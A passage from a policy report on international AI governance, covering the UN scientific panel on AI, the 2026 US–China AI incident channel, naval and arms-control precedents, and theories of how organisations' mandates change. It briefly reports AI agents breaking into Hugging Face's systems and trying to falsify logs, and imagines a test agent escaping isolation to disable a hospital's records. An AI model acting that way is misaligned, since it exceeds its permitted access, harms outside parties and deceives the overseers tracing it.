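| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | An annual UN meeting | Discuss policy and publish a summary |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | An appeal by national leaders | Put political pressure on companies and states |
| Paris Call for AI Security | A declaration with voluntary commitments | Guide signatories who choose to follow it |
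| Bridgetown Call to Action | An appeal from a summit | Encourage investment in poorer countries |
| AI risk management framework | A proposal without an agreed text | Nothing yet |
| International institution for frontier AI | An idea for UN members to explore | Nothing yet |

### The climate panel as a comparison

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has also had to avoid prescribing policy, but most people would consider it useful. It published its first assessment in 1990, and governments signed the UN climate convention two years later. They have used its reports in negotiations ever since. The AI panel's reports, however, go to a two-day meeting that cannot adopt rules, so even an excellent report may have little immediate effect.

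The two panels also differ in how much control governments have over them. Line-by-line approval by governments slows the climate panel down but makes its findings harder for them to disown later. The AI panel's founding resolution requires no such approval, so the panel can publish quickly and reach conclusions that a government dislikes. However, that government can then dismiss the report as the opinion of 40 individuals.

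Agreement on the science has not settled climate policy. Despite decades of scientific assessments, the COP31 climate conference in Türkiye ended in November 2026 without an overarching agreement (allAfrica, 2026). An AI panel could make it harder to deny a risk, but governments would still disagree about who should bear the cost of reducing it.

The AI panel's narrow remit probably helped the founding resolution pass without a vote, since a panel with inspectors would have met much more resistance. The remit has protected the panel less well since then. The United States still voted against the members, and in January 2026 President Trump ordered the country to withdraw from the climate panel, whose remit is similarly mild. The AI panel is better protected by the lack of a veto in the General Assembly, which lets a majority keep it going over American objections but not force American laboratories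 or the American testing institute to share what they know.

The Geneva seismologists also worked for years without a negotiation that needed their results, and they used the time to test a monitoring network. The UN panel's mandate does not include building or testing anything. If governments start negotiating a framework in 2027, the panel can summarize the evidence for them, but they will need to get their testing methods elsewhere, most likely from the network of national institutes, which does not include China.

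## The US–China AI dialogue and incident channel

In September 2026, in the same week as the Finnish–Norwegian appeal, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up an incident channel through which either government can warn the other of a serious AI incident. The next round of talks was due in November. As of early December, neither government appears to have published an account of it, so it is unclear whether it took place.

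### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House and the State Department led for the United States, and the foreign ministry led for China. The American delegation complained about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese delegation complained about American technology restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement.

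On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The commitment probably required little change from either government, since neither was known to be planning to let a machine launch missiles. They did not define control, agree on any way to check it, or address the warning and targeting software that could influence a human commander's decision.

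President Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, and the two governments then set up a Board of Trade to negotiate tariff cuts. AI became more prominent in September, when Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York on the 20th (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Chip export controls were not up for negotiation, and Beijing had not yet said whether it would accept. Trump and Xi met in Washington on 24 September, and by 26 September the White House had announced a deal. That is very fast for an agreement between these two governments, which helps explain why so few details exist.

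### One agreement with two names

The American and Chinese descriptions of the deal largely match. The White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, as quoted in The News International's *US, China agree on AI ‘communication channel’ after Trump-Xi summit* (2026). The Chinese wording, given alongside Abiri's opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), describes a channel for communicating about "AI-related incidents". Both describe a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange in November.

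The White House calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue and claims that both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China calls it the China–US AI dialogue. Beijing reportedly said it valued Washington's use of the new term, but this falls short of adopting it. Chinese state media were still writing "AI" in November.

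Trump changed the term because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. His administration uses "superintelligence" for AI in general, so for now the disagreement is mostly about wording. But researchers normally use the word for systems that surpass people at almost everything. If a later official read the American term in that narrower sense, the channel might not cover an ordinary AI agent that broke into a foreign computer, though it clearly would under the Chinese wording.

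The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), describes the channel as one for major AI emergencies. This small difference from Caixin's phrase could matter more, because it would exclude many of the incidents that Caixin's phrase includes.

### Shenzhen and the missing November round

Trump and Xi met again for an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. This is broader than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but it is less well documented. No written statement included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's foreign ministry said the two countries should keep AI under human control but did not mention limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti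 nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out. It is unclear whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole.

Trump told NBC that he and Xi both wanted at least minimal safeguards for AI. When asked what these would be, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, a Romanian account based on Reuters.

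The promised round of the dialogue was to be a separate meeting. United Daily News reported that the two sides had set it for 27 November and were preparing the agenda and participant list. No other outlet seems to have confirmed the date. The officials may have met quietly or postponed the meeting.

The silence on AI is a little surprising given how quickly China reported on trade talks. A farm trade group met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and the Chinese commerce ministry described the meeting the day after it ended, according to Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola*. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, which gives them another chance to announce something about AI.

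### What the channel would need

Each government must first find out about incidents at its own companies. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents.

Existing reporting rules were written for other purposes. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These reports go to a state emergency office and do not automatically reach the officials who deal with Beijing. China's cybersecurity rules require the operator of a damaged network to report a serious incident within hours, but they are aimed at the victim of an intrusion, not the developer of the model that caused it. If an American agent broke into a Chinese network, the Chinese government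 might therefore hear about it well before the US government did.

The governments must also agree on what should trigger an alert. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An alert about unauthorised access might reach a hospital in time for it to disconnect its computers, but officials would also receive many alerts about trivial break-ins. Limiting alerts to serious harm would produce far fewer of them, but most would come after the damage.

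An incident channel needs someone on duty at each end with enough technical knowledge to understand a message and enough authority to act on it. Public statements do not identify these people or explain what happens after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Triolo thinks the channel could survive periods of tension, depending on how well it protects sensitive information. An alert may have to describe the software flaw that the agent used. The foreign hospital needs this description to repair its system, but its government's hackers could use it to attack other systems. The company may also fear lawsuits or the loss of trade secrets. The governments could agree to use an alert only to deal with the incident and to keep it private, as the old US–Soviet commission did with its proceedings. But neither government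 could easily check that the other was complying.

### A hospital network abroad

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent's hacking skills on an isolated copy of a network. The isolation fails, and the agent breaks into the network of a hospital in Hangzhou and disables the hospital's patient records.

| Step | What has to happen | What is not yet publicly agreed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Detection | The hospital or the company notices the intrusion | Which logs developers must keep, and how to recognise an agent |
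| 2. Tracing | Someone connects the intrusion to the company | Whether either government must help the other to trace an agent |
| 3. Company report | The company tells Washington | A reporting duty and deadline that fit the channel |
| 4. Decision to warn | American officials judge the incident serious | The threshold, and who applies it |
| 5. Alert | An American office contacts a Chinese one | The offices, their hours and what a message must contain |
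| 6. Local response | Chinese officials pass the details to the hospital | Who may see them, and for what purposes |
| 7. Reply | Beijing acknowledges the alert and asks questions or requests help | Any duty to reply, and how quickly |

The early steps, such as tracing the agents to their operator, could take longest. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The agents had also tried to falsify logs, VOA reported. If an attack on a hospital took as long to trace, the hospital would have been without its records for a week when Washington's alert arrived. The channel might be more useful if Beijing used it to ask whether an American company was running the agent.

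Chinese officials would then have to decide whether to believe the alert, because an intelligence agency caught inside a hospital's computers might also claim that an AI test had gone wrong. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government has little reason to warn others of its own deliberate attack, so the channel is mainly for accidents, but the recipient cannot be certain whether an incident is an accident or an attack.

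The case would be even harder if a criminal had downloaded a Chinese model and run it on rented servers in a third country. The developer might not know about the intrusion, in which case a duty to report would produce no alert.

Even when a channel exists, one side may refuse to use it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined the call even though the two militaries already had agreed lines of communication.

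### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

The nearest precedent for a narrow channel between two rivals is the Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. During the 1960s, their warships followed each other closely, cut across each other's paths and pretended to attack. In May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships twice in two days in the Sea of Japan. Neither government wanted an incident like this to start a war, and they signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972, the day before they signed the ABM Treaty.

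Its main rules were practical:

- Ships operating near each other had to stay well clear, and a ship watching another could not get in its way or endanger it.
- Crews could not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships.
- Pilots had to take care near ships and could not simulate attacks on them or drop objects near them.
- Each navy had to give notice, normally three to five days ahead, of activities on the high seas that could endanger ships or aircraft.

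The agreement did not include the fixed minimum distance that the Soviet side had wanted and the Americans had resisted. The navies exchanged information about incidents through the naval attachés at their embassies. Naval officers met privately once a year to review recent incidents and discuss how the rules were working. They knew the subject and mostly kept to seamanship.

By most accounts, dangerous incidents became less common, although neither navy published a complete count. In 1973 the governments extended protection to civilian ships. The two fleets largely kept to the rules while crowded into the Mediterranean during the Arab–Israeli war that October. The annual reviews continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when the United States cut many other contacts.

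The 1972 US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement had two important gaps. It did not cover submerged submarines, and in 1984 a Soviet submarine collided with the American aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. It also did not settle disputes about where ships were entitled to go. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because Moscow denied that they had a right to sail through its territorial waters.

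This record is encouraging, but the 1972 agreement contained much more than the AI deal does. It told captains what not to do, and the messages and annual reviews supported those rules. The AI channel has no rules of conduct to support, such as a ban on testing hacking agents on computers connected to the internet. The navies also had an easier job in one respect, because a warship flies a flag and is under an admiral's command, while AI agents carry no reliable identification and most of them work for companies.

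The United States and China already hold military talks that are closer to the naval model. Their militaries held a working group and an annual meeting on maritime safety in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026. They reviewed how well both sides had followed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and set an agenda for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026). The AI dialogue could copy this format without much difficulty, but these meetings have been less durable than the US–Soviet ones. China suspended them in August 2022 over US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024.

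### Talks led by the Treasury

Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who lead the AI talks for the United States and China, are also their countries' main trade negotiators. The September discussions on AI and trade took place during the same visit to New York, and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, took part, according to The Straits Times' *US Treasury’s Bessent and China’s He Lifeng meet ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). China's commerce ministry says the two countries held the first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

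Using the trade channel for the AI dialogue has practical advantages. Bessent and He meet often and have direct access to their presidents. The diplomats who met in Geneva in 2024 were much less connected to their leaders' urgent priorities. Trade officials can also prepare AI meetings while discussing tariffs.

The disadvantage is that a trade dispute could stop the AI talks. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, less than a month after the Miami summit. Washington accuses Beijing of failing to ease rare earth supplies, and China's commerce ministry has accused the United States of double standards over a warning to American companies about new Chinese regulations, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). If the truce collapses, either government could cancel the next AI meeting to show displeasure. China also cancelled climate talks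 to show displeasure in 2022, during the same dispute over Taiwan, although the dispute was unrelated to climate.

A negotiator could also withhold agreement on an alert threshold to seek a concession on tariffs or chips. There is no evidence that anyone has done this yet. The governments have kept AI contacts going despite new chip restrictions. The US Commerce Department tightened its rules on 16 November, and the presidents still met three days later. Once the channel is running, its duty officers could work separately from the trade negotiators. The naval agreement lasted partly because naval officers ran it.

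### Divided responsibilities in both capitals

The Treasury can negotiate a channel, but it does not test AI models or respond to cyberattacks on hospitals. The Commerce Department controls chip exports and houses the American testing institute, whose staff have been asked to report informally to a White House office. Bessent had also voiced disagreement with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions, though he later played it down, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

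The Pentagon runs its own talks with the Chinese military, including a meeting on crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The two militaries are also working on a memorandum about preventing accidents. Progress has been slow because American officials disagree among themselves, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The Pentagon, the Treasury or both could end up handling an incident involving an AI-controlled drone.

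China has a similar problem, with responsibility split among several agencies. The foreign ministry led the 2024 talks, but the commerce ministry now speaks for China on the AI dialogue. The Cyberspace Administration of China supervises public AI services and requires security assessments of many of them before release, but the assessments cover political content as well as technical dangers. The national computer emergency response centre deals with cyberattacks, and the defence ministry handles military contacts.

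Chinese AI safety experts work mainly in universities, laboratories and state research institutes. Several of these institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association in early 2025, partly to represent the country in discussions with foreign safety institutes. Its members could compare test methods with the American institute, but the association is a network of research bodies and cannot order a company to hand over its logs. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which leads the ITU testing project, is closer to the government and already writes benchmarks.

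Triolo suggested that the channel's technical staff could work in existing safety institutions or in new regulators. Existing institutions would be quicker to use, though neither side's safety researchers are set up to answer an emergency call at night. Computer emergency teams already do that kind of work, so they may be better suited to receiving alerts. The testing institutes could then help work out what a model had done.

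Bessent wants the two countries to exchange testing methods as well as alerts. He said on 10 November that he expected them to share best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such exchanges would include China in discussions it has missed because it does not belong to the international testing network. They would also require more technical people than trade delegations usually bring.

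### A ceiling or a first step

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the two countries can agree on. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither wants to accept limits that might favour the other. He still sees some value in the dialogue as a way to understand the risks and build confidence.

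Sisson expected no breakthrough in November either, but thinks even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would start with a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Abiri wants to go further and proposes that the next subject be what developers must do before they release a system.

McGuire's explanation fits the record of 2026 fairly well. The presidents have agreed on broad principles at two meetings about two months apart, while Washington has continued to restrict chips and neither side has published a definition or a procedure. But his argument applies mainly to limits on what each country may develop. Naming a duty officer and agreeing when to call would neither erase the US lead nor keep China from catching up, so competition alone does not explain why these details are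 missing.

The naval precedent only partly supports those who see the channel as a first step. Other countries copied the Incidents at Sea Agreement, and in 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a similar agreement on dangerous military activities on land and in the air. But the United States kept refusing Soviet proposals to limit the navies themselves.

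## Why mandates hold, widen or shrink

The older bodies changed in different directions. The table compares eight of the bodies described so far and leaves out the US–China incident channel, which has no published rules.

| Body | Mandate | Decision rule | Funding | Access to information | Direction of change | Cause of change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group of Scientific Experts | Design a seismic monitoring system | Consensus | Members supplied stations and staff | Data that members sent | Wider, then ended as the treaty opened | Members' decisions, then treaty talks |
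| CTBTO | Prepare the test-ban system | Members vote, but can lose their vote over arrears | Members' dues | Global sensor network, no on-site inspections | More monitoring, same legal powers | Signatories let it run the network provisionally |
| Standing Consultative Commission | Discuss compliance with US–Soviet arms agreements | Both governments had to agree | Each side paid its own costs | What each government chose to reveal | Less use, then closure | New US instructions, then US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty |
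| IAEA | Check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use | Board majority, no veto | Regular budget and voluntary contributions | Accounts, inspections and samples | Wider, with heavy losses in Iran | A treaty, the Iraq scandal, political deals and war |
| Codex | Write food standards | Simple majority if consensus fails | FAO and WHO | Expert committees' assessments | Same task, more legal weight | The WTO's food safety agreement |
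| ITU | Coordinate radio use, write telecoms rules and standards | Members vote on treaties, but can decline to sign | Members' contributions | Members' proposals and expertise | Blocked on the internet, wider on AI | The 2012 split; existing resolutions |
| AI testing network | Compare testing methods | Members agree texts; taking part is optional | Each member funds its own work | Mostly public models | Narrower agenda | Members' changing priorities |
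| UN scientific panel on AI | Assess existing research | General Assembly majority appoints members | Existing UN resources and donations | Published research and voluntary help | Too new to judge | None yet |

Governments made nearly all the large changes to mandates, often outside the bodies themselves, in trade talks or treaty negotiations. Research on international organisations offers three main explanations of when governments make such changes and how much an organisation's staff can do alone.

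### Control by member states

Principal–agent theory, which comes from economics, treats an organisation as an agent that works for its members, the principals, much as a lawyer works for a client. As Gray (2018) describes in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, states gain efficiency and legitimacy by delegating work to an independent agent, but they lose some control. They therefore keep ways to restrain the agent, such as votes on its budget and limits on what its staff may see.

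If this is right, we would expect a mandate to hold where members can easily monitor the staff and drift where they cannot. We would also expect members to tighten their controls when they give an agent more to do. The IAEA fits well. When the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave its inspectors many more plants to inspect, states restricted the inspectors' access inside each plant, and the staff could not widen it themselves.

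The two superpowers gave the US–Soviet commission no independence, not even a neutral chair. This fits badly with principal–agent theorists, who, Gray notes, expect states that find cooperation difficult to give their agent more independence. A neutral judge might have helped both governments, but each would have feared a finding against itself.

Barnett and Finnemore, in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999), raise a more basic objection. A lawyer already has her own interests when a client hires her, but states create an organisation and write its mission statement, so it is unclear why its staff would want anything different from what those states want. Many officials at NATO and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe opposed their organisations' expansion in the 1990s, although some theorists have assumed that officials want bigger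 budgets and more responsibilities.

### What staff can do with expertise

Barnett and Finnemore's explanation starts with the idea that people defer to officials because officials apply impersonal rules and know things that others don't. The rules and the knowledge make officials' choices look neutral, even when those choices determine who benefits.

Officials can widen their work by changing what a word covers. The World Bank and other lenders came to include rural poverty, basic needs and economic restructuring in "development". This gave them grounds to reorganise whole rural economies and post advisers to run countries' monetary policy. Staff at the UN refugee agency similarly influence who counts as a refugee.

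On this account, mandates widen gradually and without a vote, especially in subjects that outsiders find technical. The IAEA's "significant quantity" is such a classification, because it determines how much missing plutonium matters. The choice of tests in an AI benchmark may be another, but neither gave anyone a new right of access. Many of Barnett and Finnemore's examples come from poorer countries that depend on an organisation's money or help. The United States and China need much less from a technical body and can refuse it more easily.

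A body without its own staff can't grow in this way. National governments employ everyone who works in the AI testing network, so when synthetic content dropped off its agenda, the network had no secretariat with a reason to object.

### What founders write into the rules

States may also plan for change from the start. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), argue that states deliberately design institutions to solve particular problems. They compare institutions on five features:

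- membership, or who may join
- scope, or which issues the institution covers
- centralisation, such as having one office collect information for everyone
- control, including voting rules and finance
- flexibility, or how the rules cope with new circumstances

Flexibility can be limited or far-reaching. An escape clause lets a member deal with an emergency, such as a surge in steel imports, while the other rules stay in place. A renegotiation clause or an expiry date lets members remake the whole institution. States should want more flexibility when they are less certain about the future.

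This approach explains the ABM Treaty's exit clause well, and it also explains why states sometimes move a subject to another body instead of reforming the one that handles it. For example, the countries that generate most patents took intellectual property to the WTO because it offered better enforcement than the World Intellectual Property Organization.

The test-ban treaty is harder for the theory to explain. The rule that 44 named states must ratify it has kept it out of force for thirty years, which most of the negotiators cannot have wanted. Koremenos and colleagues accept that designs can fail because states misjudge their circumstances or make mistakes. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because one can call a successful design rational and attribute a failed one to a mistake.

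Principal–agent theory seems to explain the limits on these eight bodies best. Staff expertise matters more for what happens within those limits.

### Four ways a mandate widens

Members can decide to widen a mandate, as the IAEA's Board did when it extended safeguards to larger reactors and then to fuel plants. *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (Gray, 2026) describes a more complete change. In 1948 the United States created the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation to coordinate Marshall Plan aid. When the aid wound down, the members kept meeting but produced less. In 1961 they turned the organisation into the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which took on economic policy, statistics and country reviews.

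Gray argues that a quiet period can be useful because an organisation keeps its legal authority and experience at little cost until governments want them again. This works only while the legal authority lasts. New START's commission stopped meeting in 2021, and the two governments had not revived it when the treaty expired.

A crisis can make members accept powers they had resisted, as the discovery of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme did. Even then, the IAEA's Board took six years to approve the Additional Protocol, and each state could refuse it. A crisis can also reduce a body's access, as the 2025 attacks on Iran did.

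Negotiators in another forum can also attach consequences to a body's findings, as the 1995 trade agreement did for Codex standards. Codex delegates had no vote on the change, and a government that disliked it had to object in the trade talks, where a different ministry might have represented that government.

A body's staff can widen its work in practice without any new legal text. In the 1950s the World Bank mostly financed individual projects and paid little attention to economic research. George Woods, its president from 1963 to 1968, made research central to its lending. Newly independent countries also wanted help with development, so the change had some support among members. The IAEA's use of commercial satellite images of Iran is a smaller example, though the images did not replace inspections.

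### Devices that fix or move scope

Listing the tasks is the simplest way to fix a body's scope. The Geneva seismologists' list kept them out of the dispute over inspections. But listing a task does not guarantee that the body will do it. The US–Soviet commission's list included proposals for further arms limits, but the two governments negotiated those limits elsewhere.

Under a consensus rule, one supporter can keep a body open if it continues by default, but one opponent can end it if it needs regular approval. The seismologists' body needed regular approval, so it lasted only because no government objected.

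A sunset date ends an agreement unless its members renew it. Commodity agreements typically run for five to seven years at first, according to Koremenos and colleagues. A sunset date can persuade a doubtful government to join, because the government doesn't have to commit itself indefinitely. The date also lets that government demand concessions at each renewal.

Earmarked money can be spent only on a named activity. It can support work that the regular budget does not cover, as voluntary contributions did for part of the IAEA's monitoring of the 2015 Iran deal. If the donors stop paying, the work may end even though the mandate still allows it.

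### Changing numbers without a new treaty

A treaty can also let members change certain numbers without ratifying a new text. The best-known example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It originally required industrial countries to halve their consumption of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were common in refrigerators and aerosol cans, by the late 1990s. Members can tighten such limits through a procedure called adjustment:

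1. Expert panels review the science, the environmental effects, and the available technology and its costs at least every four years.
2. A member proposes a new limit or deadline, and the secretariat circulates the proposal at least six months before the members meet.
3. Members try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can adopt the change, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
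4. The decision binds every member, normally six months after formal notice.

The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel studies which uses of a chemical have workable substitutes and advises the member countries, which make the decisions. Its experts come from industry, governments and universities. Those from industry may have a commercial interest in the panel's findings, but they also know what factories can do.

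In 1990 the members had agreed to end CFC consumption in industrial countries by 2000. In its 1991 assessment, the panel concluded that these countries could technically eliminate almost all of this consumption between 1995 and 1997. The scientific panel also reported ozone losses over populated latitudes in spring and summer. At Copenhagen in November 1992, members moved the deadline to 1 January 1996, with exemptions for essential uses such as asthma inhalers. The adjustment became binding on 22 September 1993, and no parliament had to ratify it.

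The Copenhagen meeting also added new chemicals to the protocol, including hydrochlorofluorocarbons, which many companies were using in place of CFCs. This required an amendment, because the adjustment rule can change the limits on listed chemicals but cannot add others. The amendment did not enter into force until June 1994, and it bound only the countries that ratified it.

The rule worked under favourable conditions. Chemical companies had substitutes to sell, the protocol restricted trade with non-members, and a fund helped developing countries pay for the switch. Members have adopted their adjustments by consensus, so nobody knows whether a large producer would obey an adjustment it had voted against.

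Lowering a compute threshold for AI would subject new developers to the rules, whereas the Copenhagen adjustment only tightened the limits on chemicals that the protocol already covered. Governments might therefore want more control over changes to a compute threshold.

### How often organisations die or go quiet

International organisations cease to exist more often than many scholars have assumed. Of 561 that states founded between 1815 and 2005, 218 (39 per cent) no longer existed by 2015. Those 218 lasted 23 years on average, and 47 of them lasted less than a decade.

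Gray nevertheless wrote in 2026 that international organisations "very rarely die outright". Much of the difference comes from how death is defined. The 218 deaths include 61 organisations that were replaced by a successor and 40 that merged with another or became part of it. Another 110, about a fifth of the original 561, ended without a formal handover: members dissolved 58, four founding treaties expired, and 48 had shown no activity for more than ten years. Hylke Dijkstra and Maria Debre found in *The Death of Major International Organizations* (2022) that states dissolve major organisations much less often than minor ones, though 21 major ones have died since 1815.

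An organisation can also survive without achieving much. In her 2018 study, Gray examined 70 international economic organisations between 1948 and 2013 and sorted them into three groups for each year:

| Status | Definition | Approximate share across all years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alive | Met at least once, and members traded at least as much as a standard model predicted | 52% |
| Zombie | Still active, but members traded less than predicted | 38% |
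| Dead | Inactive or missing from a standard yearbook of international organisations | 10% |

The trade model uses the size of the economies, the distance between them, and shared borders, languages and colonial histories. An organisation can move between groups. The Arab Maghreb Union, for example, held no full meeting for eighteen years until its members met again in 2012.

Gray found that organisations were more likely to be functioning if their secretariats had real independence and were in cities where people wanted to work. She measured a city's appeal by the extra pay the US State Department gives diplomats for hardship postings, which is only an indirect sign of staff quality. But the Caribbean Community's secretariat in Georgetown, Guyana, did have trouble filling senior posts. An AI testing body would also struggle to recruit, because AI laboratories can pay much more.

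These studies apply only partly to small technical bodies. Trade figures don't measure the quality of a seismic bulletin or an AI test. The count of 561 covers only organisations with at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. It also leaves out bodies that other international organisations created. Of the eight bodies compared, the IAEA and ITU clearly qualify, and the test-ban commission may.

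The count still offers some evidence. Technical and scientific organisations died less often than economic ones, and when they did, a successor was more likely to take over their work. Global organisations outlasted regional ones. However, organisations with a narrow purpose died more often than those with several functions, probably because they had less other work to fall back on. Security organisations had the highest death rate when replacement by a successor counted as survival. A body that tested whether AI models could help with weapons could be classed as either a technical or a security organisation.

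Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *What Kills International Organizations?* (2021) found that war and other outside shocks are a leading cause of death for these organisations. Losing a single member often matters less. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, which covers withdrawals from 1815 to 2014, found that one departure can leave an organisation's lifespan unchanged, while several raise the risk of death. The departure of the strongest state in a region can even prompt reforms that help the organisation survive. A two-member commission, however, cannot meet if one side leaves.

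Most of the bodies in the comparison are still operating, and the Geneva seismologists stopped because their work led into a treaty. This makes growth look more likely than it probably is. Expert groups that prepared for treaties nobody negotiated are less likely to have had their histories written, and the mortality count would miss many of them because they had no secretariat or budget. The cases may also exaggerate what a crisis can achieve, since scandals that changed nothing attract less attention than Iraq did.

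Overlooking failed bodies also makes it harder to tell which features help a body survive. In 1902 governments created a secretariat to standardise the names of drugs, a technical task at least as harmless as ITU's. It had only nine members when the First World War began, and its work soon stopped for lack of money and travel. The World Health Organization took up the task after 1948. Someone who studied only ITU, which survived both world wars, might conclude that a useful technical task is enough for a body to survive.

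## How bargains between two powers affect a standing body

Rival powers could often save a great deal of money by agreeing to limit their weapons, but they rarely do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the main obstacle is inspection. A government won't accept a limit unless it can check that its rival is complying, but the access it needs to do so also exposes the rival's other secrets, such as weak points in its defences. Sometimes any access that would satisfy one side would be unsafe for the other. A standing body can help if both powers trust it, but they often have reasons not to.

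### Too little access to deter, too much to be safe

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state can arm, and the other can respond by fighting, arming itself or offering a deal. For a deal with inspections to work, the inspections must be likely enough to catch cheating to deter the first state from trying it. They must also reveal so little else that the second state would rather keep the deal than exploit what it has learned.

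A simplified example with invented numbers shows how these conditions can conflict. Suppose a state gains 6 by cheating, loses 10 if it is caught, and is caught with probability p. It gains nothing on average by cheating if 10p is at least 6, so p must be at least 0.6. The deal is worth 4 to the state, but it loses 12p² through the secrets inspectors learn. This loss rises faster than p because inspectors start with the least sensitive places and have to enter more sensitive ones to become surer. The state accepts inspections only if 12p² is no more than 4, so p cannot exceed about 0.58. No value of p meets both conditions, so there is no deal.

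Now suppose a trusted body does the inspecting and reports only whether the state is complying. If that halves the cost of leaked secrets to 6p², the state can accept any p up to about 0.82. Any value between 0.6 and 0.82 then supports a deal. Other changes matter too:

| Invented case | Lowest p that deters cheating | Highest p that is safe | Is a deal possible? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case | 0.60 | 0.58 | No |
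| A trusted body halves the leakage cost | 0.60 | 0.82 | Yes |
| A looser limit reduces the gain from cheating to 5 | 0.50 | 0.58 | Yes |
| More secrets on site double the leakage cost | 0.60 | 0.41 | No |

In the last case, a trusted body that halved the leakage cost would only bring the ceiling back to 0.58, which is still too low. The looser limit reflects Coe and Vaynman's point that a deal allowing a state a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden weapons matter less.

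If inspections leaked nothing useful, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting cheating was, because they could add inspectors until cheating was no longer worthwhile. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that their main results also hold when both states can arm.

### Inspectors, missiles and battleships

Iraq in the 1990s shows what happens when an inspected state doesn't trust the inspecting body. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed UNSCOM, the UN commission checking its disarmament. The inspectors had good reason to search Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to question the security office that had concealed the programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office protected him. The United States was trying to have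 him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact coup plotters. American officials took Iraq's obstruction as a sign that it was hiding weapons.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles went better partly because the negotiators changed the inspections. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed access to almost any missile facility at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms itself. In the second round it asked for access to a single production plant, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. Political changes in the Soviet Union also helped. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power between the rounds, and Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals were mostly using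 secrecy to hide waste and incompetence.

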